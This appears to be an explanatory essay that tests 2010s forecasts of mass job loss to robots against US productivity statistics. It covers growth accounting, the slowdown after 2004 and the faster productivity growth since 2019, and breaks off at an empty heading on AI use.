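# The productivity slowdown and the 2010s forecasts of mass job loss to robots

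## What was predicted, and how productivity figures can test it

In the 2010s, technology writers in rich countries predicted that robots, self-driving vehicles, delivery drones and software that learns from examples would soon put very large numbers of people out of work. Economists meanwhile reported that productivity, roughly output per hour of work, was growing unusually slowly. The two claims seemed to conflict, because a machine that takes over a worker's job should raise output per hour for the workers who remain.

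The first claim was made in stronger and weaker forms. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the MIT economist David Autor (2015) illustrated the new anxiety with *The Second Machine Age* (2014), where Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee warned that computers and robots were acquiring ordinary human skills "at an extraordinary rate". The most quoted number came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who put 47 percent of US jobs at risk of automation. They were estimating what machines could technically do, not what employers would do. One Silicon Valley commentator went much further, expecting technology to eliminate 80 to 90 percent of US jobs within 10 to 15 years. *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017) cites that forecast with scorn.

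Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) helped document the second claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They found that US output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the rate of the preceding decade, and that growth slowed similarly in 28 of 29 other rich countries.

A forecast that a machine will take a job predicts that engineers will get the machine to work, that they will do so by the date given, and that employers will then need fewer people. Any one of these predictions can be wrong even if the others are right. Productivity figures mainly test the last one.

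### What the statistics measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, lists many things that can raise it: new technology, more skilled workers, better management, larger scale, or more equipment for each worker. Economists call the last of these capital deepening, a rise in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour worked. Growth in multifactor productivity, also known as total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

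A formula from the economist Robert Solow connects the three measures. Write *a* for capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. The rest, 1 − *a*, is the labour share, the part that goes to workers. Then

growth in output = *a* × growth in capital + (1 − *a*) × growth in hours + multifactor productivity growth

and subtracting growth in hours from both sides leaves

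**growth in output per hour = *a* × growth in capital per hour + multifactor productivity growth.**

Income shares are the weights because, in competitive markets, each input earns what it adds to output. The formula also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output. Neither assumption holds exactly. Multifactor productivity is whatever is left over, so it includes the resulting errors as well as the effects of technology, management and scale.

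Suppose capital's share is 40 percent, capital per hour grows by 2 percent a year and multifactor productivity by 0.7 percent. Output per hour then grows by 0.4 × 2 + 0.7 = 1.5 percent. The US figures for 2007 to 2019 look much like this. In BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year, of which capital deepening contributed 0.7 points and multifactor productivity 0.6. BLS separates out a further term, 0.3 points in those years, for changes in the education and experience of the workforce. (The parts add up to 1.6 because of rounding.)

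A firm that replaces workers with robots raises its capital per hour worked, so part of the effect is counted as capital deepening. If the robots produce more than their cost would suggest, the extra output is counted in multifactor productivity. Labour productivity includes both effects, so it is the natural measure for testing claims about job loss.

It is also the measure most closely tied to living standards, since over the long run people can consume only what they produce. Small differences in its growth rate compound. Output per hour doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent a year and in about 70 years at 1 percent. Over a 40-year working life, it grows by a factor of 2.2 at the higher rate and only 1.5 at the lower. The US average from 1948 to 2018, according to BLS's *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, was 2.2 percent. After a century of such growth, according to Autor, an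 average US worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Averages don't show who gets the gains, though, and pay keeps up with output per hour only if the labour share holds steady.

### The arithmetic of mass job loss

Many readers took the 47 percent figure as a forecast. If those jobs vanished over 20 years while output stayed the same, 53 workers would make what 100 made before. Output per worker would be 1/0.53, or 1.89, times its old level, which works out to growth of about 3.2 percent a year. That is roughly twice the productivity growth that BLS measured from 2007 to 2019 from all causes together. Frey and Osborne gave a loose time frame, "perhaps a decade or two", and over a single decade the required rate is 6.6 percent a year. Output would also have grown. If it had kept growing at its 2007 to 2019 rate of 2.1 percent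 a year while the jobs disappeared over 20 years, output per worker would have had to rise by about 5.4 percent a year.

*Where's the Productivity Growth?*, from Dean Baker's Washington think tank, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, made the same point without calculations. It argued that if robots were having a large effect on jobs, productivity growth should be soaring, but that it had collapsed.

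Comparing job losses with productivity growth is most useful for telling two kinds of job loss apart. When machines replace workers, firms produce the same output in fewer hours, so output per hour rises. It need not rise when firms cut both output and jobs because customers are spending less. High unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, combined with slow productivity growth, looks much more like the result of weak spending. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a set of slides from his time at BLS, Michael Handel finds the same confusion in earlier automation scares, when commentators mistook a downturn in the business cycle for a lasting effect of technology.

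Firms also have to buy the machines, so investment figures offer a second check. Autor found that US spending on information-processing equipment and software in early 2014 was only 3.5 percent of GDP, a level last seen in 1995. Lawrence Mishel, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, looked instead at the capital stock, whose growth slowed from 5.0 percent a year in 1995–2002 to 1.7 percent in 2007–2014. Cloud computing weakens this check a little, because firms increasingly rent computing over the internet, and the OECD (2026), the rich countries' economic organisation, warns that such services blur the line between investment and everyday purchases. Still, unrecorded investment in automation equipment would have to be very large to reverse a slowdown of that size.

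### Where the test is weak

The 3.2 percent figure assumes that people who lose their jobs do no other work. Most displaced workers do find other work, and the figure depends heavily on what that work is. The table starts with 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and in its scenario machines take over 47 of the jobs in 20 years with no loss of output.

| What the 47 workers do next | Total output | People working | Growth in output per worker, per year |
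|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 53 | 3.2% |
| Jobs as productive as their old ones | 147 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Jobs a quarter as productive | 112 | 100 | 0.6% |

The outcome in the bottom row would be easy to miss in national statistics. Slow productivity growth is therefore strong evidence against mass unemployment caused by machines, but only weak evidence against a large movement of people into worse jobs. Handel observes that Frey and Osborne never made clear which of the two they meant.

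Occupational statistics can partly cover this gap, because a mass movement of workers should change the mix of jobs. Atkinson and Wu, writing for a think tank that favours faster innovation, measured this change with US census data back to 1850. They took the difference between each occupation's growth and the growth of all jobs, added up the absolute differences, and divided the sum by total employment at the start of the decade. Under the 2010 occupational categories, this "churn" peaked at 46 percent in the 1960s and fell to 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent in 2010–2015. The last figure covers five years rather than ten, so it does not show that churn was still falling, as Atkinson and Wu suggest. Churn in the early 2010s seems to have been similar to that of the 2000s, and well below its 1960s level in both periods.

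Mismeasurement might also explain why the predicted gains don't appear in the productivity figures. Many digital services are free to users, so they add little to measured output however much people value them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the idea seriously but cite four studies, using different methods and data, that reject it as the main explanation for the slowdown. They also point out that earlier statistics missed benefits too. If the statistics had missed an extra 3.2 percent of growth a year from 2007 to 2019, the uncounted output in 2019 would have been worth nearly half of measured output.

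The hardest objection to dismiss is that the technology may have been too new to affect the productivity figures. Electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them and they keep improving. Firms that adopt such a technology spend heavily at first on training, software and reorganisation, much of which the statistics do not count as investment. Measured productivity growth can slow at first and rise later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that, because of such delays, optimism about the technology's future and disappointing statistics about the past can both be right.

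New machines can take decades to spread. Atkinson and Wu date the self-service elevator to the 1920s, yet the number of US elevator operators kept rising, to 114,473 in 1950, and did not fall to nearly zero until about 1990. But a machine that too few firms use to raise output per hour has not yet replaced many workers either. The J-curve can therefore reconcile weak productivity growth with a forecast of job losses in the 2030s, but it does little to support the claim, common in the press of the 2010s, that robots were already taking jobs.

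### Tasks, occupations and the amount of work

Much of the gap between what machines could do and what happened to employment comes from treating a job as a single thing. A task is one piece of work, such as counting out cash or searching a contract for a clause. An occupation is the bundle of tasks under a job title, and the bundle varies from worker to worker. In a BLS article on occupations often cited in writing about automation, Handel gives the example of accountants. Software may replace those who mainly prepare tax filings without affecting others with the same title.

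Displacement is the loss of people's work to machines, and it happens task by task. The effect on an occupation depends partly on the tasks that remain. Autor argues that these usually become more valuable. Work can fail if any one task is done badly, he reasons, so when machines do most tasks cheaply and reliably, more depends on the ones people still do.

Employment in making a product equals the units sold times the labour needed for each unit. Automation reduces the labour per unit, but it also tends to lower the price, and the resulting increase in sales raises demand for workers. This is called the scale effect. Cash machines are the standard example. Autor, drawing on work by James Bessen, reports that the number of tellers per US bank branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while cheaper branches helped to raise the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent.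 Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and the number of tellers went from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though their share of all jobs fell.

The scale effect seldom preserves every job by itself. Suppose wages make up half of a product's cost and a machine halves the labour needed. Even if the machine is free, the price falls by only a quarter, and sales would have to double to keep everyone employed. In farming, sales did not grow enough to preserve jobs because people do not eat proportionally more when food gets cheaper. Farming's share of US workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000.

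People spend the money that automation saves on other things, so economists reject the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work and each job a machine does leaves one fewer for people. Atkinson and Wu found no decade since 1850 in which technology directly created more jobs than it destroyed; for 2010–2015 they counted about six created for every ten lost. They admit that deciding which changes were due to technology took a good deal of judgement. In their account, higher spending created most of the replacement jobs, and these were chiefly in existing occupations such as nursing and shop work.

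Even if the fallacy is rejected, the new jobs may not be good ones. Some of the spending goes to restaurant meals, cleaning and haircuts, where productivity rises slowly, and this shifts the outcome toward the bottom row of the table. Although Autor expected human work to remain valuable, he wrote that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

Americans had much the same argument in the 1950s and early 1960s, which led Congress and President Lyndon Johnson to set up a national commission on automation in 1964. Handel writes that the issue faded when growth picked up in the later 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent.

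Earlier fears of automation had better support in the productivity figures than those of the 2010s. The chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress wrote in his introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), that output per hour had grown about 3 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous 35 years. Yet unemployment was falling when he wrote. Fast productivity growth therefore does not prove that jobs are running out, though slow growth is good evidence that machines are not yet replacing workers on a large scale.

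## The United States: why productivity growth slowed after 2004

The weak productivity growth of the 2010s was the second long slump in the United States since the Second World War. Economists usually divide the postwar period where the pace of growth changed. Chad Syverson (2016) calculated growth in output per hour for each period in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. The last column shows his quarterly rates compounded.

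| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 107% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 33% |
| 2005 to third quarter of 2015 | 1.3% | 15% |

Output per hour rose almost as much in the ten years from 1995 as in the previous 21 years. Economists still argue about what caused the slump that began in 1973. Much of the disagreement about the 2010s is over whether the boom of 1995–2004 or the slow years before and after it should count as normal.

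By the official measure, output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, well below the average since 1947 of 2.2 percent reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose 20 percent over those twelve years, instead of the 30 percent it would have risen at the long-run rate. An hour of work at the end of 2019 therefore produced about 8 percent less than it would have at the long-run rate, and about 14 percent less than at the pace of the 1995–2004 boom.

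### The break came before the recession

The slowdown started before the recession that began at the end of 2007, although the recession looks like the obvious cause. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, review several statistical attempts to date the slowdown. One test, which looks for shifts in average growth in the postwar series, finds slowdowns after the first quarters of 1973 and 2006 and a pick-up after the last quarter of 1995. Chance alone would produce breaks this clear only about one time in a hundred. A different model puts the switch to slow growth at the end of 2004. Methods that allow for gradual change place the peak growth rate in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

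Multifactor productivity grew more slowly in the three years before the recession, from the end of 2004 to the end of 2007, than it did from then until the end of 2019. Some economists noticed the slow growth at the time, and professional forecasters had begun to lower their long-run expectations before the recession started.

John Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that data by industry and by state did not support the theory that the housing and finance bubble of the mid-2000s had distorted the figures. He found the slowdown in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, and he estimated that trend growth had returned to roughly its 1973–1995 pace. His result is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of job loss, because if software had been replacing large numbers of people, output per hour should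 have accelerated in those industries.

The recession may still have worsened the slowdown. Firms that cannot borrow or sell may cut research, and several theorists have built models in which such cuts hold productivity down for years. One team fitted such a model to US data and estimated that the recession deepened a slowdown already under way. Fernald and his co-authors are cautious about that result, because a model built to link recessions to productivity will tend to produce that effect. They give more weight to studies of earlier recessions in rich countries, which found lasting damage to employment but little to output per hour. Fernald estimated that a fall in what the economy could produce accounted for about three-quarters of the gap in 2013 between actual output and its pre-recession trend, and that weak demand accounted for the rest.

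Weak investment is another candidate. Lawrence Mishel's figures showed the growth of the capital stock dropping sharply after the early 2000s, and the formula in the previous section would count that as a cause of slower growth in output per hour. But firms buy equipment partly in response to productivity. When multifactor productivity grows slowly, the economy grows slowly and firms need less new equipment. To allow for this, Fernald and colleagues measure capital against output instead of against hours. Capital per hour equals capital per unit of output times output per hour, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Substituting this into the earlier formula, with *a* again as capital's share of income, and collecting terms gives

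**growth in output per hour = *a*/(1 − *a*) × growth in capital per unit of output + multifactor productivity growth/(1 − *a*)**

plus a term for the education and experience of workers. In the earlier example, where capital's share was 40 percent, the old formula credits multifactor productivity with 0.7 points of the 1.5 percent growth in output per hour. The new one credits it with 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2 points, and leaves only 0.3 for capital, because capital grew just half a point faster than output.

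On this accounting, capital and workforce changes together added at least as much to US productivity growth after 2007 as they had in 1995–2007, so slower multifactor productivity growth explains at least the whole slowdown. *Why is Productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2021), a study of five rich economies, attributes the slowdown to both multifactor productivity and capital deepening. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because weak multifactor productivity growth caused part of the fall in capital deepening.

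### Gordon: the great inventions came earlier

Multifactor productivity is a residual, so knowing that it slowed does not tell us why. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University gives the most pessimistic explanation in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 were exceptional. Electric light and motors, cars, running water, modern medicines and the telephone changed how people worked, travelled and kept house, and how long they lived. Many of these changes can happen only once. A family that already has running water cannot save the labour of carrying water again. Gordon thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life, mostly communication, information and entertainment. He sees the boom of 1995–2004 as a one-off and the present slowdown as a continuation of the one that began in 1973.

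The table above fits this reading well. Growth was slow in about 32 of the 42 years after 1973, and Fernald's estimate of the trend supports the same reading. But the record is short, with only one boom and two slumps, and it would look much the same if new technology raised productivity in waves.

In the American Economic Association interview *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017), Syverson compared computing with electrification. After firms had electrical machines, productivity grew slowly for about two decades, quickly for a decade, slowly again, and then quickly a second time. The economic historian Paul David suggested that such delays occur because firms first use a new technology to replace an old one and only later work out what else it makes possible. "We haven't hit our second wave yet," Syverson said of computing.

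Neither man could prove his case from past growth rates, because they disagreed about future inventions. In his 2018 conference slides, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson listed "false hopes" among the possible explanations and acknowledged that some past technologies had disappointed. Pessimists also differed over how long the slump would last. The online essay *Draft for comment* contrasts Gordon's talk of "the death of innovation, the end of growth" with the view of Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen agreed that the easy gains were gone but wrote in the subtitle of his 2011 book that America would "(eventually) feel better".

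### More researchers for each advance

Perhaps inventions still matter as much as ever but cost more to make. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with an equation that many models of long-run growth share:

**productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers**

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example from Bloom and his co-authors is Moore's law, the doubling about every two years of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The doubling continued for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, explains that these are "effective" researchers, a number they calculated from semiconductor firms' research spending. An 18-fold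 increase over 43 years means that research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, halving roughly once a decade.

Other fields show the same pattern. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort is about 20 times its 1930s level, but productivity growth is lower.

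The finding does not by itself explain the timing of the slump after 2004. In these data, research productivity falls fairly steadily for decades, which would make growth fade gradually rather than jump in 1995 and drop again ten years later. Fernald and colleagues therefore treat the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as background. On their account, information technology raised growth above a falling trend for about a decade, and the slowdown came when that boost ran out.

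The equation also counts any slowdown in growth as a fall in research productivity, even if the research was good and nobody used it. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy better seed because they haven't heard of it or think it risky. Yields would stagnate, and the equation would show this as a fall in research productivity.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas directly by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. According to the Asterisk essay, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50 percent since 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. Patents might have become more trivial, so the team also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording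 differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

Fort and colleagues also found a fairly steady link between faster growth in a firm's patents and faster growth in its output per hour. The decline was in the part of productivity growth that patents do not account for. The Asterisk essay attributes the slowdown to markets, citing a study of US census data in which the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. National productivity growth depends on more productive firms taking business from less productive ones, so it can slow even if every firm keeps improving.

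Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Share prices rise less than they used to when a firm wins a patent, which the essay interprets as a sign that markets reward good inventions less. But share prices would also rise less if the inventions themselves were worth less.

Fernald and his co-authors describe two theoretical models that could connect the slump in markets with the earlier boom. In one, information technology first lets the most efficient firms expand into new lines of business. Later they mostly compete with each other there, so they expect less profit from innovating, and new firms stay out. In the other, firms need expensive software to compete, and the cost keeps challengers away. In both models the boom causes the slump some years later, which fits the timing better than a steady decline in research productivity does.

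### Could free digital services fill the gap?

Search engines, online maps, social networks and free video became part of daily life as measured productivity growth slowed. Because they are free, they add little to GDP, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. In a 2016 paper, Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown.

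Syverson took average quarterly growth in output per hour in 1995–2004, 0.711 percent, and subtracted the 0.330 percent of the following period. He compounded the difference over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015. Since 1.00381 to the power 43 is 1.178, output would have been 17.8 percent higher without the slowdown. That percentage of GDP, then about $18.1 trillion a year, is $3.2 trillion. The productivity series leaves out farms, government and some other activity, so he built one for the whole economy, in which the slowdown is a little smaller. It gave a gap of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person a year. He used this lower figure, which is easier for mismeasurement to explain. He estimated for Chicago Booth, his business school, that the gap had reached about $3 trillion by 2017.

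To account for the slowdown, free services would need to have been worth $8,400 more per person in 2015 than in 2004, when people already had free services such as broadcast television.

To see whether this was plausible, Syverson collected estimates of consumer surplus, the amount people would pay for something beyond its price. Most of the studies covered home broadband. People need a connection to use free services, so what they would pay for one reflects the value of what it gives them access to. He updated each estimate to 2015.

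| Basis of the estimate | Value in 2015 | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching from dial-up to broadband | $17–26 billion | about 1% |
| Household demand for broadband, two studies | $54–96 billion | 2–4% |
| Detailed data on households' broadband purchases | up to $132 billion | 5% |
| Time people spend online | $842 billion | 31% |

The largest figure uses a method devised by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, which treats the hours people spend on something as part of its price. Syverson made generous assumptions, counting 10.8 hours a day as leisure and valuing each hour at the average after-tax wage, $21.90, even for people without jobs. A year of leisure was then worth about $86,300 a person. He added disposable income of $42,100 and took 3 percent of the total, Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate of the internet's value, to get about $3,850 a person.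 He multiplied this by the number of people with broadband and subtracted the equivalent sum for 2004. The result, $842 billion, is less than a third of the missing output he was trying to explain.

If the statistics were missing growth from digital services, the measured slowdown should have been larger in countries that used those services more. Growth slowed in nearly every rich country, but across 25 of them he found no relation between the size of the slowdown and the share of homes with broadband. He also examined the industries that make digital products and run digital services, which produced only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. To supply all the missing output, their real output per worker would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years. Output per worker in durable-goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, rose by 83 percent over that period.

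Syverson's remaining test compared national income with output. Firms pay the people who build free products, so their wages count as income even if the products bring in no sales. Measured income did exceed measured output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. However, the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it coincided with unusually high profits and a fall in labour's share of income.

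The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein, quoted by the Wellesley College economist Daniel Sichel, argued that "official data understate the changes of real output and productivity". Even if he is right, the slowdown could be real, because earlier statistics missed gains too. For measurement error to explain the whole slowdown, the yearly understatement of productivity growth would have had to be about 1.5 percentage points larger after 2004 than before. Syverson does not rule out new errors for particular products, but he concludes that "much if not most" of the slowdown is real.

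Even if free services were worth trillions of dollars, they would be weak evidence for the forecasts of job loss. Free video benefits viewers, but that doesn't show that any employer needs fewer workers.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson also helped develop the theory of the J-curve, in which the statistics miss what firms invest in reorganising around a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a formal model of the idea and applies it to US data.

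Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. One year it takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around new software. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth as much as the ten units the firm gave up, counting it as output would leave productivity unchanged. The next year all 100 employees return to production, and the new way of working adds two units, for a total of 102. Measured productivity rises by 13 percent, but it would rise by only 2 percent, the return on the redesign, if the previous year's output had included the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

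In the terms of growth accounting, the error has two parts:

**error in measured multifactor productivity growth ≈ *u* × growth in uncounted assets − *v* × growth in uncounted investment**

Here *u* is the share of income that the uncounted assets earn and *v* is uncounted investment as a share of output. When a technology is new, uncounted investment grows quickly and the assets are still few, so the error is negative and official growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the assets keep earning income, and official growth is too high. If the investment and the assets grow at the same steady rate, the two terms nearly cancel. The statistics can therefore leave out a lot of investment every year with little effect on measured growth, and the J-shaped error appears only when the pace of that investment changes.

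The three economists used stock market values to estimate the size of investments that nobody records. If investors value a firm's software at far more than the firm paid for it, the difference suggests how much the firm has spent putting the software to use. After adjusting for investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US multifactor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

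That number is the total gap between measured and corrected productivity by 2017, including everything missed in earlier decades, not just during the slump. If the whole gap had opened after 2004, correcting for it would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth since then, compared with a slowdown in output per hour of about 1.5 points. But firms were also spending heavily on computers and reorganisation during the 1990s, so some of the gap must date from then, and correcting for that part would make the boom look stronger too. The effect on growth after 2004 must therefore be smaller than 1.1 points, and possibly much smaller.

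Artificial intelligence can't explain the start of the slump either, because growth had slowed by 2006, several years before firms began to invest much in the machine-learning systems that inspired the forecasts of the 2010s. For those first years, the J-curve explanation has to rely on older software and hardware. Fernald found that growth slowed in industries that use a lot of information technology, but this doesn't settle whether the J-curve explains the slowdown, because those industries would also have done most of the uncounted investing.

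During the dip, firms use more labour than their sales seem to require, because some employees are reorganising the work. The theory therefore fits later job losses better than early ones.

### Which explanations fit together, and which predicted a recovery

Most of these accounts can be true at once. Ideas could have been getting harder to find for decades while information technology hid the effect from 1995 to 2004. The end of that boost would then have caused the break that Fernald dates to the mid-2000s, and Gordon's history of invention is consistent with most of this. Uncounted investment may have made the slump look deeper than it was, and uncounted free services may have added slightly to that effect. Goldin and colleagues likewise conclude that no single explanation is enough, and they include mismeasurement among those they combine. In the five countries they studied, manufacturing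 contributed more to the slowdown than any other sector. In the United States, manufacturing output per hour grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

Few of these explanations conflict directly. Fort's team and Bloom's disagree about whether research itself has become less productive, and both can be right only if a patent now represents a smaller advance. Gordon and the economists who proposed the J-curve can agree about the past, but they made different predictions about future productivity growth.

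Gordon expected slow growth to last. Bloom and colleagues' result implies the same unless research effort grows faster or researchers become more productive. If the slowdown was a measurement error, there was no slump and so no recovery to expect. Fernald and colleagues, using data up to 2022, saw little sign that the slow trend had changed. The J-curve theory predicted that measured growth would rise, and growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not say when the rise would come, so a pick-up is good evidence for their theory only if it appears in the industries that had spent the most on software and on reorganising around it.

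## The United States: faster productivity growth since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates that US output per hour in business outside farming grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Since the end of 2019, output has risen by 2.7 percent a year and hours worked by 0.4 percent. Output per hour is now about 17 percent higher than it was at the end of 2019, and about 5 percent higher than it would have been if it had kept growing by 1.5 percent a year.

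Faster growth in output accounts for about 0.6 points of the 0.8-point rise in productivity growth, and slower growth in hours for about 0.2. Between 2007 and 2019, output grew by 2.1 percent a year and hours by roughly 0.6 percent. Hours would have fallen, rather than grown more slowly, if firms had been replacing workers on the scale that writers forecast in the 2010s. Productivity growth of 2.3 percent a year is also less than half the 5.4 percent that losing 47 percent of jobs over 20 years would have required.

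### Quarterly figures and revisions

News reports usually quote growth in a single quarter, which BLS annualizes by calculating how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. BLS first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent. On 8 December it raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest in six years. Its estimate of growth within the quarter had risen from about 0.9 percent to about 1.2 percent, mostly because of newer data on output, and annualizing made the difference about four times as large.

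Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. BLS had first estimated 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the same new data raised the annual figure by only 0.3 points.

Estimates for other quarters have also changed considerably, both up and down. The table combines releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics with figures from Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* for the end of 2025 and from Quartz (2026) for the start of 2026.

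| Quarter | First estimate, annualized | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but did not revise output. This was the main reason its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

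Early estimates of annual productivity growth are also risky. In a Barron's interview early in 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent and credited AI. The official figure, according to Truflation, was 2.1 percent.

### The pandemic swings

Output per hour rose sharply in 2020 and then fell back. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Syverson (2026) judges that most of this was a quirk of measurement. When restaurants and hotels closed, most of the lost hours were low-paid ones in which workers produced less than average, which raised the average.

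If 80 workers each produce $100 an hour and 20 produce $40, the average is $88. If half of the second group lose their jobs, the average rises by 6 percent, to about $93, though nobody has become more productive. The average falls again when they return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures part of this effect by tracking the age, education and gender of the workforce. It found that changes in this mix added a record 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth in 2020 and nothing in 2021, when lower-paid workers came back.

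Leaving out the pandemic years makes little difference to the average. Syverson finds growth of about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Sandy Batten, an economist at the data firm Haver Analytics, got 2.7 percent a year by starting at the beginning of 2023 and using the data available in January 2026. The gap shows how much the choice of dates matters over so short a period.

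The comparison with the 2010s also depends on the dates chosen. Business productivity grew by only 1.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. Research covered in the World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) attributes this slow growth to "excess layoffs" in the Great Recession. If firms panicked and cut too many workers, output per hour would have jumped during the recession and then grown slowly as they rehired. The BLS baseline of 1.5 percent starts at the end of 2007 and includes both phases, so it is the fairer comparison.

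### New firms, tight labour markets and weak hiring

As the pandemic eased, Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates. This raises national productivity if it shifts workers to more productive firms, and Syverson notes that its timing matches the start of the faster growth. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in 2021 and 2022. A stronger test would measure how much of the national growth came from firms improving and how much came from workers moving between them.

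Reallocation also explains the early years better than the recent ones, because job-switching has since slowed. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributes the recent growth partly to the many workers who found better jobs after the pandemic and became more skilled by staying in them. He also credits heavy investment in equipment and research.

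Brynjolfsson and Georgios Petropoulos argued in 2021 that low unemployment would help raise productivity growth by pushing up wages and giving firms a reason to economise on labour, as Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2021) reported on his technology blog. This may have prompted some investment that is raising productivity now. But that pressure is hard to see in 2026, when hourly pay has risen by only 0.7 percent over the year after inflation and employers are hiring few people.

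Weak hiring has become a common explanation for the faster productivity growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, so arithmetically weak hiring accounts for nearly all the growth in output per hour. But this does not explain how firms produced 2.6 percent more with almost no extra labour. They may have found better methods, in which case productivity growth could continue, or they may be working their existing staff harder, in which case they will eventually have to hire and productivity growth will slow.

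### Data-centre investment

Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres, which house the servers that run AI and other software. The spending counts as output when it happens, and the equipment then adds to capital per hour worked.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and an imported server adds nothing to US output. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth and subtracted net imports. These items contributed meaningfully from 2025 to early 2026, but the net amount swung widely from quarter to quarter because surges in imports offset much of the investment. The remainder raises national output per hour only if the people doing the work produce more per hour than the average worker.

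Syverson gives two further reasons to doubt that data centres started the pick-up. AI investment was still small relative to the economy when growth accelerated. He also finds the same pattern in total factor productivity, so extra equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether AI use has raised productivity yet

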